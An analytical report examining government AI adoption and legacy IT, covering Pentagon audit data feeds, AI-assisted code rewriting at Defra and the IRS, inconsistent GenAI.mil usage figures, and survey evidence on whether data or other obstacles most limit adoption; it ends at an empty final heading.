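The committee recommended, among other things, that the government track the money set aside for repairs and step in when progress is slow. Officials have repeatedly postponed this. PublicTechnology's *GDS and Treasury monitor departments to prevent diversion of funding* (2025) reported in December that the target had slipped from January to May 2026, although the Treasury and the Government Digital Service were already watching for departments that spent the money on something else. By May the target was autumn 2026, which was also the target for a method of measuring what old systems cost, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026).

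Nobody can tell how much the departments have repaired since 2024. Baroness Lloyd, a minister, told the House of Lords in April 2026 that DSIT had suspended its reporting scheme in 2025 because it was a burden on departments (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026). She pointed to £20 billion for digital priorities across government, but that money covers far more than old systems.

In June 2026 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) listed legacy systems as one of four barriers to digital government, alongside hype, dependence on a few suppliers and reliance on foreign technology. The committee argued that old systems put citizens' data at risk and make services harder to connect. In October the government promised an action plan by the end of the year for setting up a taskforce on the problem, according to UK Parliament's *Government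 unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026). The government also told the committee that its financial systems did not allow it to publish its annual spending on digital projects.

The same complaint predates the current interest in AI. In December 2021, the Public Accounts Committee found "no clear plan to replace or modernise legacy systems", according to Computer Weekly's *Defra's tech review reveals legacy IT issues across government*. Horton (2026) reports in *Public sector reform ‘will stall’ without legacy IT overhaul* that Re:State blames decades of underinvestment and a fragmented digital strategy.

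By November 2025 the environment department, Defra, had moved 137 outdated applications to supported platforms, according to THINK Digital Partners' *Defra ramps up 300 million digital overhaul to tackle legacy IT* (2025). It had also upgraded more than 31,000 laptops from Windows 7 to Windows 10, but Microsoft had stopped supporting Windows 10 by the time Defra reported this. Moving an application to a supported platform makes it safer, but doesn't necessarily let other programs read its data.

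### How fast old systems disappear in the United States

The US figures are better for judging speed, because GAO has followed a fixed list of systems. In 2019 federal agencies named 65 systems as most in need of modernisation. By February 2025 they had finished 28, or 43%, and hadn't started on three. If they continue at about five a year, they will finish the remaining 37 around the middle of 2032. The later ones are probably harder, so that date is more likely to be too early than too late. GAO had singled out ten of the 65 as the most critical, and agencies had finished three of those. The Department of Health and Human Services did not expect to finish its system until the end of fiscal year 2035.

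For its 2025 review, GAO asked 24 agencies to name their three worst systems. It received 69 and scored them on 16 attributes. The 11 with the highest scores were between 23 and 60 years old and together cost about $754 million a year to run. Agencies had complete modernisation plans for only three of the 11, and the Pentagon had no plan for the oldest, which manages defence contracts.

The $754 million is less than 1% of the more than $100 billion that the federal government spends on IT each year. Roughly 80% of that budget goes to running existing systems, which include modern ones, so people are wrong to quote that share, as they often do, as the cost of old technology. GAO notes that agencies don't have to report which of their investments are legacy.

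Replacements can also fail. The Department of Veterans Affairs has tried four times since 2001 to modernise its health records and abandoned the first three. It paused the fourth in 2023 after complaints from clinicians and veterans, and later resumed it. At the Federal Aviation Administration, planned modernisations of air traffic control systems can take more than 12 years on average.

GAO's scoring has the same limitation as the British estimate. The attributes GAO describes are mostly about age, support, cost and security, so a high score shows that a system is risky to keep, not that its data is hard to copy.

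### The Pentagon's audit runs on copies

The Pentagon has decided that it can't wait for its legacy systems to be replaced. It has failed eight times to get a clean audit opinion on its department-wide accounts, and wants one for fiscal year 2028. Jules Hurst, its chief financial officer, said that modernising all the systems involved within two years was "not feasible" and could delay the audit, according to *Major changes to Pentagon’s financial auditing strategy hinge on War Data Platform* (Vincent, 2026).

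Officials instead identified 70 critical systems that account for most of the department's financial data and set up recurring feeds from them into the War Data Platform, formerly called Advana. Databricks software takes in the data, and Palantir's Foundry then reconciles the transactions by checking that each one's records agree as it passes between systems.

The old approach to auditing the Pentagon relied largely on internal controls in each system, such as limits on who can approve a payment. If the controls are sound, auditors can test fewer of the figures. The Pentagon's controls were often unsound, and fixing them one system at a time was slow. With copies of the records in one place, software can compare them directly. If the Army buys $4 million of spare parts, for example, the software can match the contract with the payment and the delivery, and flag the payment if nothing was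 delivered.

Accenture Federal Services beat four other bidders for the main platform integration contract, which is worth up to $821 million over five years, according to *Accenture Federal Services Wins $821M CDAO Task Order for War Data Platform* (Edwards, 2026). The audit is only one reason for this spending, since the platform is also supposed to supply standardised data to AI agents and other applications across the department. At its maximum value, the contract would average about $164 million a year, and the Pentagon must also keep paying for the old systems.

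In November 2026 Hurst announced that about 56% of the department's assets were under clean opinions, the first time the share had passed half. This is an improvement, but officials don't seem to have published how much of it came from the platform. The department is also combining 25 opinions into eight, so future percentages may be hard to compare with past ones.

#### Errors that survive the copying

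Copying records to the platform doesn't by itself correct them. Suppose a warehouse holds 90 engines, but a clerk recorded a delivery of 100, and the accounting system took its figure from the clerk's entry. The software passes both records because they agree, and only someone who counts the engines will find the mistake. Reconciliation catches errors that make two records differ, but it misses errors they share and transactions nobody entered.

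Copying can also add errors. A failed transfer may leave out a day's transactions, and a repeated transfer may count them twice. If an analyst corrects a figure in the platform but nobody changes the source, the department has two versions of the same account, and the next feed may overwrite the correction.

The Inspector General's audit of May 2026 had already criticised the platform's weak safeguards against such errors. Those findings concerned non-financial feeds, and the financial feeds may have better checks. But both are on the same platform, and an AI agent that draws on both would be only as reliable as the weaker feed.

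Hurst has also said that the department won't use *material weaknesses*, serious flaws in its controls, as a main measure of progress before 2028, although it intends to fix them in the long run. This is defensible if the goal is to check whether the figures are right, but less reassuring for AI, because weak controls in the source systems will keep producing wrong entries after the audit.

### AI that rewrites old code

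Copies would be less attractive if replacing a system became much cheaper, and the British government thinks AI can lower the cost. DSIT tested AI tools for repairing old code with Defra, and Mian told the Public Accounts Committee that the tools had done nine months of work in four weeks. Beyond the Vote reports that Defra's staff then carried on without DSIT's help and that DSIT extended the pilots to four more public bodies. Lloyd called the pilots "extremely successful".

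Defra has since set up a Legacy Application Programme. In the method that Defra's *What is LAP?* describes, a model first reads the old application's source code and other material and writes a document that sets out what the application has to do. An AI agent then builds a replacement from that document, in a loop that runs without step-by-step human direction. Working from the document instead of translating the old code line by line avoids copying a 30-year-old design into a new language, but the new program will lack any rule that the model overlooked.

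The tenfold figure is uncertain. Nine months is presumably an estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI, and DSIT doesn't seem to have published how large the applications were or whether the four weeks included full testing. DSIT was also promoting the tools to a committee that had criticised its slow progress.

An earlier trial found a much smaller gain. The Government Digital Service's *AI coding assistant trial* (2025) made 2,500 licences available across central government between November 2024 and February 2025, and participants saved an average of 56 minutes a working day, about an eighth of a seven-and-a-half-hour day. But they were doing ordinary programming, and the estimate is based partly on surveys, in which people can easily misjudge their own time. The tools have also improved a great deal since. AI may be better suited to rewriting an existing program, because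 the old code already contains most of the specification.

Critics have focused on code quality. Martin Reynolds of Harness, a company that sells software for testing and delivering code, said that engineers still had to edit 85% of the government's AI-generated code by hand, according to ITPro's *UK government programmers trialed AI coding assistants from Microsoft, GitHub, and Google*. Reynolds has an interest in stressing the work that follows coding, and editing a draft can still be quicker than writing code from scratch. Neither DSIT nor Defra seems to have published how often rewritten applications failed their tests or had to be returned to the old version, which would be the best evidence of the code's quality.

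The IRS has also used AI to improve the performance of master-file code that it had already converted to Java. Its experience suggests that writing the new code may not be the slowest part of replacing a legacy system. The agency was testing the converted engine in May 2024, but the first parts did not go into regular production until mid-2025.

Suppose a replacement takes five years, with two for writing code and three for testing, moving the data and retraining staff. If AI makes writing the code ten times faster, that part takes about ten weeks, but the whole project still takes 3.2 years, or 36% less time. AI can also speed up testing, for instance by running the old and new programs on the same cases and sorting the differences.

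Someone then has to decide how to handle the differences. If two versions of the master file agreed on 99.99% of about 163 million taxpayers, they would still disagree on around 16,000. The new code might be wrong in some of those cases. In others, the old code may have been making the same mistake for 40 years, and someone with authority over the tax rules would have to decide whether to correct it.

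## Assistants that spread without prepared data

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform, opened on 9 December 2025 and had a million users a month later. The department did not have to repair its records first. The IRS, by contrast, has spent almost 30 years replacing the software that holds its taxpayer accounts and has not finished. GenAI.mil is the strongest counterexample to the claim that poor data holds back AI adoption in governments and militaries. How much it shows depends on what the user counts measure and what users can do with the platform.

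Opening the platform took little preparation. Google had already trained the first model, Gemini. According to Joint Base San Antonio, staff needed only a common access card, the Pentagon's standard identity card, and a connection to its unclassified network. *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a message on their computers on the first day read "I want YOU to use AI". Some staff had never heard of the platform, and a senior enlisted leader in the Air Force told DefenseScoop that it had been "shoved into our face".

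Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave three reasons why few people had previously used AI at work, none of them a data problem. In DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026), he said that staff had not known where to find it, what they could use it for or what the rules were, although many already used it at home.

### How many people use it

Officials have given at least ten counts since the launch, and they don't all measure the same thing.

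| Date | Count | What the speaker said it was |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-December 2025 | 500,000 | Users within a week (Google) |
| Early January 2026 | 1 million | Users within a month (Google) |
| Early February | 1.1 million | "Unique users" |
| 23 April | 1.2 million | "Discrete users" (Jacob Glassman, research and engineering) |
| 23 April | Over 1.3 million | People "actively" using it (Gavin Kliger, chief data officer) |
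| 14 May | Over 1.2 million | Users (Cameron Stanley, AI chief) |
| 12 June | 1.5 million | People using AI "every day" (Michael) |
| 26 June | Over 1.6 million | People who have used it (CDAO) |
| 30 June | 1.7 million | Users (Stanley) |
| 22 September | 1.7 million | People who have used it (James Mazol, research and engineering) |
| 22 September | About 500,000 | People using it "pretty much every day" (Mazol) |
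| 24 September | Over 2 million | Users in one week |

Most of these figures seem to be counts of everyone who has ever opened the platform. Such a count can't fall, so Stanley's May figure, which was lower than Kliger's April figure, was probably out of date or measured something slightly different. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) reports a clearly narrower count from a conference, that of near-daily users. Half a million people is about 17% of the department's 3 million staff, or 29% of those who have tried the platform.

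Michael's figure of 1.5 million daily users is almost certainly the number of people who had ever used the tool. Two weeks later, the CDAO (2026) announced that over 1.6 million people had used it, and it is hard to believe that nearly all of them used it every day.

The number of prompts is another check on Michael's figure. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reports that by 22 May the platform had 1.3 million users and had processed more than 57 million prompts. That is about 44 prompts per user in more than five months, or about 500,000 a day across the department over roughly 115 working days. If each person who logged on sent five prompts, only about 100,000 people used it on an average day. For Michael's figure to be right, daily traffic in June would have had to be at least three times the earlier average, even if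 each user sent only one prompt.

By the same arithmetic, Mazol's figure of 500,000 looks a little high, unless traffic grew a lot over the summer. It may have, since ChatGPT and Grok joined the platform on 31 August. Mazol also worded his claim loosely, describing people who "seem to be" using it nearly every day.

*GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported that figure two days after Mazol put the number of people who had ever used the platform at 1.7 million. More people can't have used it in a week than have ever used it. Most likely, Mazol's figure was out of date, because *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reported that Stanley had already given the same number in June. The two new chatbots could then have brought in several hundred thousand people during September. The weekly figure may also have counted someone who opened both Gemini and ChatGPT as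 two users. Either way, a weekly count doesn't show that 2 million people use the platform regularly, particularly in the weeks after a launch.

### The starting figure of 80,000

Officials compare the platform's users with an earlier figure of 80,000, but accounts differ on whom it counted and when. Michael said there were 80,000 AI users in December 2025. Fortune (2026) reported this as the number of staff using commercial AI tools, while Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, reported it as the number of GenAI.mil users at launch. Mazol dated the figure to the start of Trump's second term, almost a year earlier, and applied it to everyone in the department using generative AI.

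The 80,000 figure may have come from an older chatbot, NIPRGPT, which the Air Force Research Laboratory built from publicly available models and released in June 2024. More than 80,000 members of the Air Force and Space Force tried it in about three months, according to Military Times (2024). By December 2025, when the Air Force was about to close it, 700,000 people across the Pentagon had used it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*. So 80,000 can't be the number who had tried generative AI by then, although it could be the number using it regularly at some point.

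The size of the increase depends heavily on the baseline. An increase from 80,000 to 1.7 million is 21-fold. Comparing the number of people who had ever used each chatbot gives an increase from 700,000 to 1.7 million, or about 2.4-fold. This is still fast for nine months, but it looks much more like a continuing trend than a sudden release of pent-up demand.

NIPRGPT also spread without prepared data. Most of its users gave it their own documents to search, using retrieval-augmented generation. The Army blocked NIPRGPT from its networks in April 2025, citing cybersecurity and data governance, not the state of its records.

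The Pentagon doesn't seem to have published a newer count since September, and there may not be a better one soon. In November, after the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office, experts urged the Pentagon to keep giving the public the kind of information the old office had supplied, according to Vincent (2026), *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*.

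### What the users can do

The three measures of adoption look very different on GenAI.mil, and so does the data that each one needed.

| Measure | Evidence | What the Pentagon needed first |
|---|---|---|
| Access | About 3 million staff may open it | An approved host and a trained model |
| Use | About 500,000 people use it nearly every day | Files that the users already had |
| Use | Staff had built over 100,000 agents by mid-April | Instructions, and sometimes documents, from whoever built them |
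| Integration | Staff can search more than 50,000 policy documents through it | A collection that the department had already gathered |
| Integration | A task force is building it into the work of particular units | Whatever records each unit's work depends on |

The count of people who have ever used it, 1.7 million, belongs between the first two rows. It is cumulative, so it still includes anyone who asked a single question in December.

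Everyday use works because the user makes the connections that the software lacks. In Michael's example, an employee preparing an annual report to Congress loads all the relevant papers and asks for a draft, which takes five hours instead of 200. The employee already has the right to see those papers, knows which office to ask for a missing one and can tell the final version from an old draft. If a paper is in an obsolete system, the employee opens it on a screen and saves a copy. Silos, old software and unexplained records remain, but a person deals with them one file at a time. Users had uploaded 6.9 million documents by May, about five per user.

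This works for 40 papers, but it wouldn't work for the Army's 12 years of maintenance transactions or for a task that requires checking the stock of spare parts every hour.

The evidence that the platform saves time consists mostly of examples that officials chose. According to Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google's latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026), Kliger's team described a user at Navy Recruiting Command who built a personnel database in three months instead of several years, and a laboratory director who cut the drafting of contract requirements from weeks to hours. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026), Glassman described a short-staffed team whose report to Congress was, by its own account, its best in five years. Glassman also doubted that there would be "cold, hard metrics" for all the gains, and compared the task to measuring what staff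 gained by moving from typewriters to Microsoft Word. But the Pentagon could measure some of the gains by giving the same drafting task to two groups of staff, one with the platform and one without, and having reviewers grade the results without knowing which group produced them.

Some of the use isn't voluntary. Glassman said staff were "pressurized" to use the tools after the department lost people through a resignation scheme, and one official told Vincent that staff who hadn't run a product through AI at least once were not welcome in the official's office. Such pressure raises the user count whether or not the work improves.

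### A hundred thousand agents

Google added a tool called Agent Designer to the platform on 10 March 2026 (Kelly, 2026, *Gemini for Government*). A user describes a task in ordinary language and the tool sets up an agent to do it, with no programming. In *Launch of Agent Designer*, the Department of War promised that these agents could carry out multi-step tasks, use various data sources and be shared between colleagues.

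Pentagon staff built more than 103,000 AI agents in under five weeks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) cites an official's count of about 1.1 million sessions, or roughly 11 per agent, where a session is one person using one agent once. Some popular agents have thousands of sessions a week, so many of the others must have had only a few, and some were probably experiments that their makers tried once. At 180,000 sessions a week, the platform's 1.2 million users ran an agent about once every seven weeks on average.

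Later figures are inconsistent. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told Congress in May that the platform had "deployed" over 60,000 agents, fewer than staff had built by April. The difference may be agents that staff never finished or shared. Officials also published a total of 870,000 sessions in May, lower than April's total, although a running total can't fall. At the end of June the CDAO counted "hundreds of thousands" of agents, and four days later Stanley counted more than 100,000. The number of agents is therefore a weak measure of anything except interest in building them.

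The popular agents draft standard documents, such as reports on the lessons of an exercise or estimates of what an operation would need. Others turn images into written descriptions or analyse financial files. A person is supposed to check each draft. These agents are useful, and their reusable instructions save users from explaining the same task every week, but they mostly do what an assistant already does. An agent that checks the depot and sends a supply request does much more than one that only drafts the request.

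The official who got more done with Claude at home than on government systems told Vincent in September that GenAI.mil had no API, no link to the inbox and no way to build agents. The last complaint seems to contradict the figure of 100,000 agents, but the official may have meant agents like those available at home, which can open files, run programs and send messages.

The other two complaints matter more for integration. An API would let the department's engineers call the model from their own software, so a logistics program could send it each day's failed orders and put the answers back in the right place. Without one, a person has to copy text between the two programs. Similarly, a model with no link to the inbox can draft a reply to a message that someone pastes in, but it can't detect when a message arrives. These connections are missing partly because of security rules and product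 design, and better records wouldn't create them.

### First steps towards integration

On 26 June the CDAO began moving GAMECHANGER, its search engine for defence policy, into GenAI.mil. Users got a test version first, and the office expected the full one later in the summer. Users would no longer have to find and upload the right regulation before asking about it, so the move counts as integration, though limited.

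Linking the assistant to policy documents was also about the easiest case. The CDAO already had the documents in one place, they are meant for staff to read, and language models can use them without labels. The system only looks things up, so it needs no permission to change records. A similar link to personnel files or repair histories would run into most of the obstacles that don't arise with policy documents.

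The GenAI.mil Task Force is working on integration, the harder kind of adoption. It is streamlining work for units such as the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps, according to *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026). The number of processes now running on the platform would measure integration, but no official seems to have published it.

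In testimony to Congress, Stanley listed users, people trained and agents for GenAI.mil, but data connections for the Maven Smart System and the War Data Platform. These were two-way sharing with logistics and personnel data sets, new sources of intercepted signals, and commercial data that arrived within 24 hours of a request. Maven, a targeting system, has perhaps a twentieth as many users as the GenAI.mil chatbot, but it couldn't do its job without those feeds.

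### What civilian trials measured

The British government has published better evidence on time savings than the Pentagon has. Its Government Digital Service gave Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs, to 20,000 civil servants for three months from the end of September 2024. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reported that participants saved an average of 26 minutes a day, about 6% of a seven-and-a-half-hour day.

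The figure has the same weakness as the one from the coding-assistant trial, because participants estimated the savings themselves. They may not have counted the time they spent correcting drafts, and there was no comparison group. The large sample doesn't remove any bias that all the participants shared.

The Department for Business and Trade gave out 1,000 Copilot licences for the last three months of 2024 and studied their use through surveys, usage records, interviews and observed tasks. Users were generally satisfied but used Copilot only about once per working day on average. They wrote some documents faster, but those who analysed data in spreadsheets were slower and less accurate than colleagues without Copilot. The department found no robust evidence that the time saved made people more productive, although measuring productivity was not the evaluation's main aim.

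Both trials used models from 2024. Current models are far better, especially with spreadsheets, so the results are a poor guide to how much time an assistant would save now. They are more useful as a warning against judging a tool by its user count, since thousands of people can use and like a tool that changes little of what their office produces.

Copilot can also search a user's own email and files, which the official in September wanted GenAI.mil to do. This requires no data-sharing agreement, because Copilot can access only what the user could already open. It therefore integrates with one person's data without giving offices any new access to each other's.

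### What the federal inventory counts

US civilian agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, but the Pentagon doesn't have to. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared the inventories of 11 agencies and found that their reported uses rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Uses of generative AI, which includes chatbots, rose from 32 to 282.

All other kinds of AI, which include most models that agencies train on their own records, grew from 539 entries to 828, or by about 54%, while generative AI grew almost ninefold. This difference is weak evidence that the need for prepared data slowed some uses more than others. Generative AI was new on the market and started from almost nothing, so it would probably have grown faster anyway. Agencies may also have become better at reporting.

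An entry in an inventory can be a plan, a trial or a system in daily operation. When GAO reviewed an earlier round in 2023, agencies had listed about 1,200 uses, but most were plans and about 200 were in production. Those proportions are too old to apply to 2026, but they show how far a total can overstate the number of systems in use.

Inventories also give every entry the same weight. A chatbot open to 100,000 employees counts as one use, and so does a model that three scientists use to sort photographs of fish. If the Pentagon did take part, GenAI.mil and its 1.7 million users could appear as a single line.

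## Whether data is the main obstacle

An AI system that works on an agency's own records needs those records, but it also needs a contract, a security approval and staff who can use it. Officials can truthfully call each of these an obstacle, but a minister or general would still not know which one to fix first.

### Present, necessary and binding

An obstacle is *present* if it makes a project harder or slower, and *necessary* to remove if nobody can use the system until someone has dealt with it. Many old databases contain duplicate records, for example, but a model that forecasts next month's workload may still be usable. An obstacle is the *binding constraint* if removing it alone would speed adoption more than removing any other single obstacle.

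Suppose a benefits office wants AI that reads a claimant's file and drafts a decision letter. Four teams start on the same day. Engineers need 18 months to connect and clean the records, security staff need 15 to approve the system, buyers need 12 to agree a contract, and trainers need 6 to prepare the caseworkers. If the teams can work side by side, the office can use the system when the slowest team finishes:

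*T* = max(18, 15, 12, 6) = 18 months

| What the office halves | Slowest task afterwards | Months until use | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data work | Approval, 15 | 15 | 3 |
| Approval | Data work, 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Contract | Data work, 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Training | Data work, 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Data work and approval | Contract, 12 | 12 | 6 |

Data work is the slowest part of the project here, but halving it shortens that task by nine months and the project by only three, because approval then becomes the slowest part. Even perfect records on the first day would save no more than three months. Spending money on approval alone does not shorten the project, but once the office has halved the data work, only faster approval can shorten it further.

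The order of the tasks matters as much as their length. If the trainers have to wait for an approved system, approval and training together take 21 months, so the data work has three months to spare and halving it doesn't shorten the project. Approval can also depend on the data work. If security staff spend the last five months of approval checking connections to other databases, they can't start those checks until the connections exist. The project then takes 23 months, and halving the data work cuts it to 15. The Pentagon requires a written agreement for each connection across a system's security boundary, so this second case is probably closer to what happens with an integrated system.

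The best evidence would be the start and end dates of each task in a few hundred projects, but no government seems to have published such records. That leaves surveys of officials, audits, comparisons between countries, and the few cases in which someone removed only one obstacle.

### What officials name

Britain's National Audit Office (NAO) ran one of the more careful surveys, though it is now old. In autumn 2023 it asked 89 public bodies how far they agreed that each of 13 things was a barrier to implementing AI, and 87 replied. According to *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024), the share that agreed was 70% for difficulty recruiting or keeping staff with AI skills, 70% for a lack of funding, 67% for unclear legal liability, 62% for a lack of available or good-quality data, and 31% for procurement.

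About seven more bodies agreed that skills were a barrier than agreed that data was. The shares for the 13 barriers add up to 620%, so the average body agreed with about six of them. A body with two months of data work ahead of it and one with two years could both have agreed about data, so the survey measured which barriers were present, not which one limited adoption most. Most respondents were also predicting, since only 32 of the 87 had any AI fully deployed. The most informative result may be that about 21% of bodies said data was not a barrier, against 7% for skills, which fits the idea that the need for data varies a lot between uses.

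The NAO also asked government bodies where help from the centre of government would be very important. Improving data access and quality came eighth out of 11, with 51%, far behind sharing knowledge about AI (74%) and understanding the law (70%). That could just mean bodies see improving their data as their own job.

The consultancy EY (2026) has newer figures from a late 2025 survey of 131 US federal leaders in finance, IT and human resources, 38 of them from the Pentagon. Their top barrier depended on the goal EY asked about. For efficiency in general, budget constraints ranked highest among the barriers EY published (34%). For modernising IT, the skills gap ranked highest (44%), ahead of slow procurement (32%). For using AI more widely, the top barrier was the difficulty of integrating it with legacy systems (48%), followed by a shortage of AI skills (44%). The margin of error is nine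 percentage points, so another sample could easily reverse the order of those two AI barriers.

Other surveys rank other obstacles first. EY (2025) found that 62% of 492 government leaders in 14 countries felt constrained by privacy and security concerns, while 45% had inadequate data infrastructure, but they were asked about data and digital tools in general. In a survey of US federal IT leaders by Google Cloud, which sells AI to governments, the top obstacle was the risk of attack and other security problems. The *cross-agency survey of use cases for artificial intelligence (AI)* by New Zealand's Government Digital Delivery Agency lists the barriers that organisations reported most often, but gives no percentages.

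| Survey | Respondents | Data or old systems | Skills | Money | Law, privacy or security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Use of artificial intelligence in government*, autumn 2023 | 87 British public bodies | 62% (data) | 70% | 70% | 67% (legal liability), 56% (security) |
| EY, August–September 2024 | 492 leaders, 14 countries | 45% (data infrastructure) | Not published | Not published | 62% |
| EY, November–December 2025 | 131 US federal leaders | 48% (legacy systems) | 44% | Not published for AI | Not published for AI |
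| Google Cloud, January 2026 | 250 US federal IT leaders | Not published | Not published | Not published | 48% |
| Government Digital Delivery Agency, 2026 | 59 New Zealand organisations | Not among the top barriers | Among the top | Among the top | Among the top |

Respondents also tend to choose from the answers they are given. An earlier New Zealand survey asked about the key risks of AI and offered security, privacy, ethics and bias, staff skills, workforce impacts, cost and "other". According to the New Zealand government's *Full results*, ethics and bias received 72 responses and false outputs (answers a chatbot makes up) received five. False outputs weren't an option, so people presumably wrote them in. Few officials would now rank false outputs last. Poor data wasn't an option either, and it doesn't appear in the results.

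New Zealand is also the only country with trend data. The number of AI uses its organisations reported doubled to 545 in 2026, and the number in operation tripled to 167. In the same survey, key barriers such as gaps in staff capability, worries about security and privacy, and a lack of internal support fell markedly for the first time. This is what one would expect if those barriers had been the main limit on adoption. But generative AI was the most common technology and administration was among the most common areas of use, so many of these projects probably needed little from the organisations' records.

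Some survey figures suggest that data comes first. EY's 14-country survey classed the top fifth of respondents as "pioneers", and 88% of them had deployed data and digital infrastructure, against 58% of the rest. This comparison is partly circular, because EY picked the pioneers for being further ahead in deploying digital tools, which include infrastructure. The gap was also wider for digitising or automating existing processes (76% against 33%).

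KPMG (2026), another consultancy, reports that 37% of its government respondents claimed to have highly mature data management. New Kerala (2026) gives the sample as 115 leaders and adds that 48% planned to put AI into production at scale within a year. So at least 11% of the sample planned to scale up without claiming highly mature data management. They may be overconfident or planning uses that don't need it. KPMG also reported that governments were struggling to integrate data across functions, and 43% said they had hit roadblocks in scaling up.

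### Thirteen purchases

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examines how federal agencies buy AI, using 13 purchases at the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government. GAO's auditors read 44 contracts and agreements, interviewed officials at those agencies and at the Department of Commerce, and grouped the problems they found into six areas.

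| Problem area | An example that officials gave |
|---|---|
| Access to experts | Veterans Affairs lacked the technical knowledge to write good criteria for choosing a supplier |
| Rights to data and intellectual property | The disaster agency, FEMA, could not share a model's damage assessments with other agencies, because it had not obtained the rights |
| Slow contracting | Contracts under the standard federal rules can take two years to award |
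| Requirements and contract terms | Maven's early contracts were too vague for officials to hold suppliers to their weekly deliveries |
| Testing | No universal tests exist, because AI services vary so much |
| Price | A supplier wanted about $300,000 per vehicle per year to license targeting software for a new Army combat vehicle |

The Army rejected that last offer, which would have cost more than $500 million a year in licences alone.

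The six areas don't include the state of the agencies' own records, but this is weaker evidence against data as the main obstacle than it looks, because GAO's method explains much of the omission. The auditors asked people who make or support purchases about challenges in *acquiring* AI. They kept the issues that officials at most of the five agencies had raised, then checked that all five had them, so a data problem that crippled only one agency could be left out. Every project in the sample also had a contract or agreement, and an office that gave up because its records were unusable would probably never have signed one.

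Data does come up in the six areas. Some officials running the more established projects told GAO that data was paramount and that the government should prioritize owning data over acquiring algorithms. FEMA's sharing problem comes from a contract that created a silo. FEMA staff also found that the damage model had difficulty telling types of dwelling apart, and they expected it to do worse in regions unlike those in its training images. This is a shortage of suitable training data, but the auditors discuss it as an example of an undocumented lesson.

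Three of the 13 systems had closed by February 2026. One of them, at Veterans Affairs, searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal intent. The department dropped it in January 2023, before it entered production, because it didn't improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. By the department's account, better data-sharing rules or faster contracting would not have saved it. Some systems aren't worth adopting even when data and contracting pose no obstacle.

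GAO got a somewhat different list of obstacles when it asked about *using* generative AI. Harris (2025), a GAO director, testified to Congress in *Veterans Affairs* that the department's officials named federal policy, technical resources and budget, delays in security authorisation, recruitment, and the protection of sensitive data. The officials said that privacy policy can prohibit them from sharing information with other agencies, and that strict security requirements may prevent research in some areas. Unlike the list for buying AI, this one includes legal access to data. It still omits the quality of the records, perhaps because generative models can often work without labelled examples. Despite these problems, the department reported 229 uses of AI in 2024, up from 40 the year before.

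### Staff, contracts and computing power

Recruitment figures are stronger evidence of the skills shortage than officials' opinions. About half of the digital and data jobs that the British civil service advertised in its 2024 campaigns went unfilled, and 70% of departments had trouble recruiting and keeping such staff, according to Think Digital Partners' *Government faces uphill struggle with AI* (2025). The Pentagon can't easily measure its own shortage. The GAO found that the department had not finished defining who counts as an AI worker and had no timetable for doing so, FEDweek reports.

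Empty posts don't always slow adoption, though. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026. These vacancies delay projects that have to wait for the office's advice, but they may speed up projects that can go ahead without it, while making them less safe.

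Skills and data are also hard to separate. The benefits office's records take 18 months to prepare, but with twice as many engineers the work might take 10 or 12. A manager could correctly call this delay either a data problem or a staffing problem. The Army's data centre had to deal with the same data owners as everyone else, but it had better people and opened silos with 25 borrowed specialists. The IRS's old code is hard to change partly because the programmers who understand it are retiring. A ranking that puts skills at 70% and data at 62% is therefore often comparing two descriptions of the same delay.

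Governments have probably done more to improve their data than to build a workforce with digital skills. The OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026), which covers most OECD members, mainly rich democracies, reports that eight in ten member countries have a government-wide system for exchanging data, but only six countries have a dedicated strategy for digital talent in government.

Contracting seems to be an obstacle less tied to data. If the benefits office's contract took two years, as Veterans Affairs leaders told GAO some do, the project would take that long however good the records were. Agencies often avoid the wait by ordering through an existing contract. FEMA did this to meet a deadline for software that helps communities plan for natural disasters, but the existing terms didn't let it require testing after the award. This shortcut helps most with chatbots, because the General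 Services Administration reached government-wide agreements with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in August 2025.

The most popular argument that data is the main obstacle compares GenAI.mil, which spread in weeks, with integrated systems, which take years. A chatbot needs no prepared records, but a standard one also avoids a custom contract, a separate security approval for each database, and most of the training. The comparison therefore can't show which of these obstacles slows the integrated systems.

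Computing power has been less of an obstacle than data so far, but it becomes a bigger one as adoption grows. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told a conference in September that computing capacity "is going to be difficult for us to overcome", as Harper reported. He was talking about running models as well as training them, and wanted staff to match the size of the model to the task. Agents make the problem more urgent. GenAI.mil handled roughly 500,000 prompts a day in the spring. If 100,000 people each started one agent a day, and each agent called a model 100 times, that would make 10 million calls a day. The agent figures are invented, but they illustrate how opening the records to agents could move the constraint from data to computing without making adoption much faster.

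### When someone removes one obstacle

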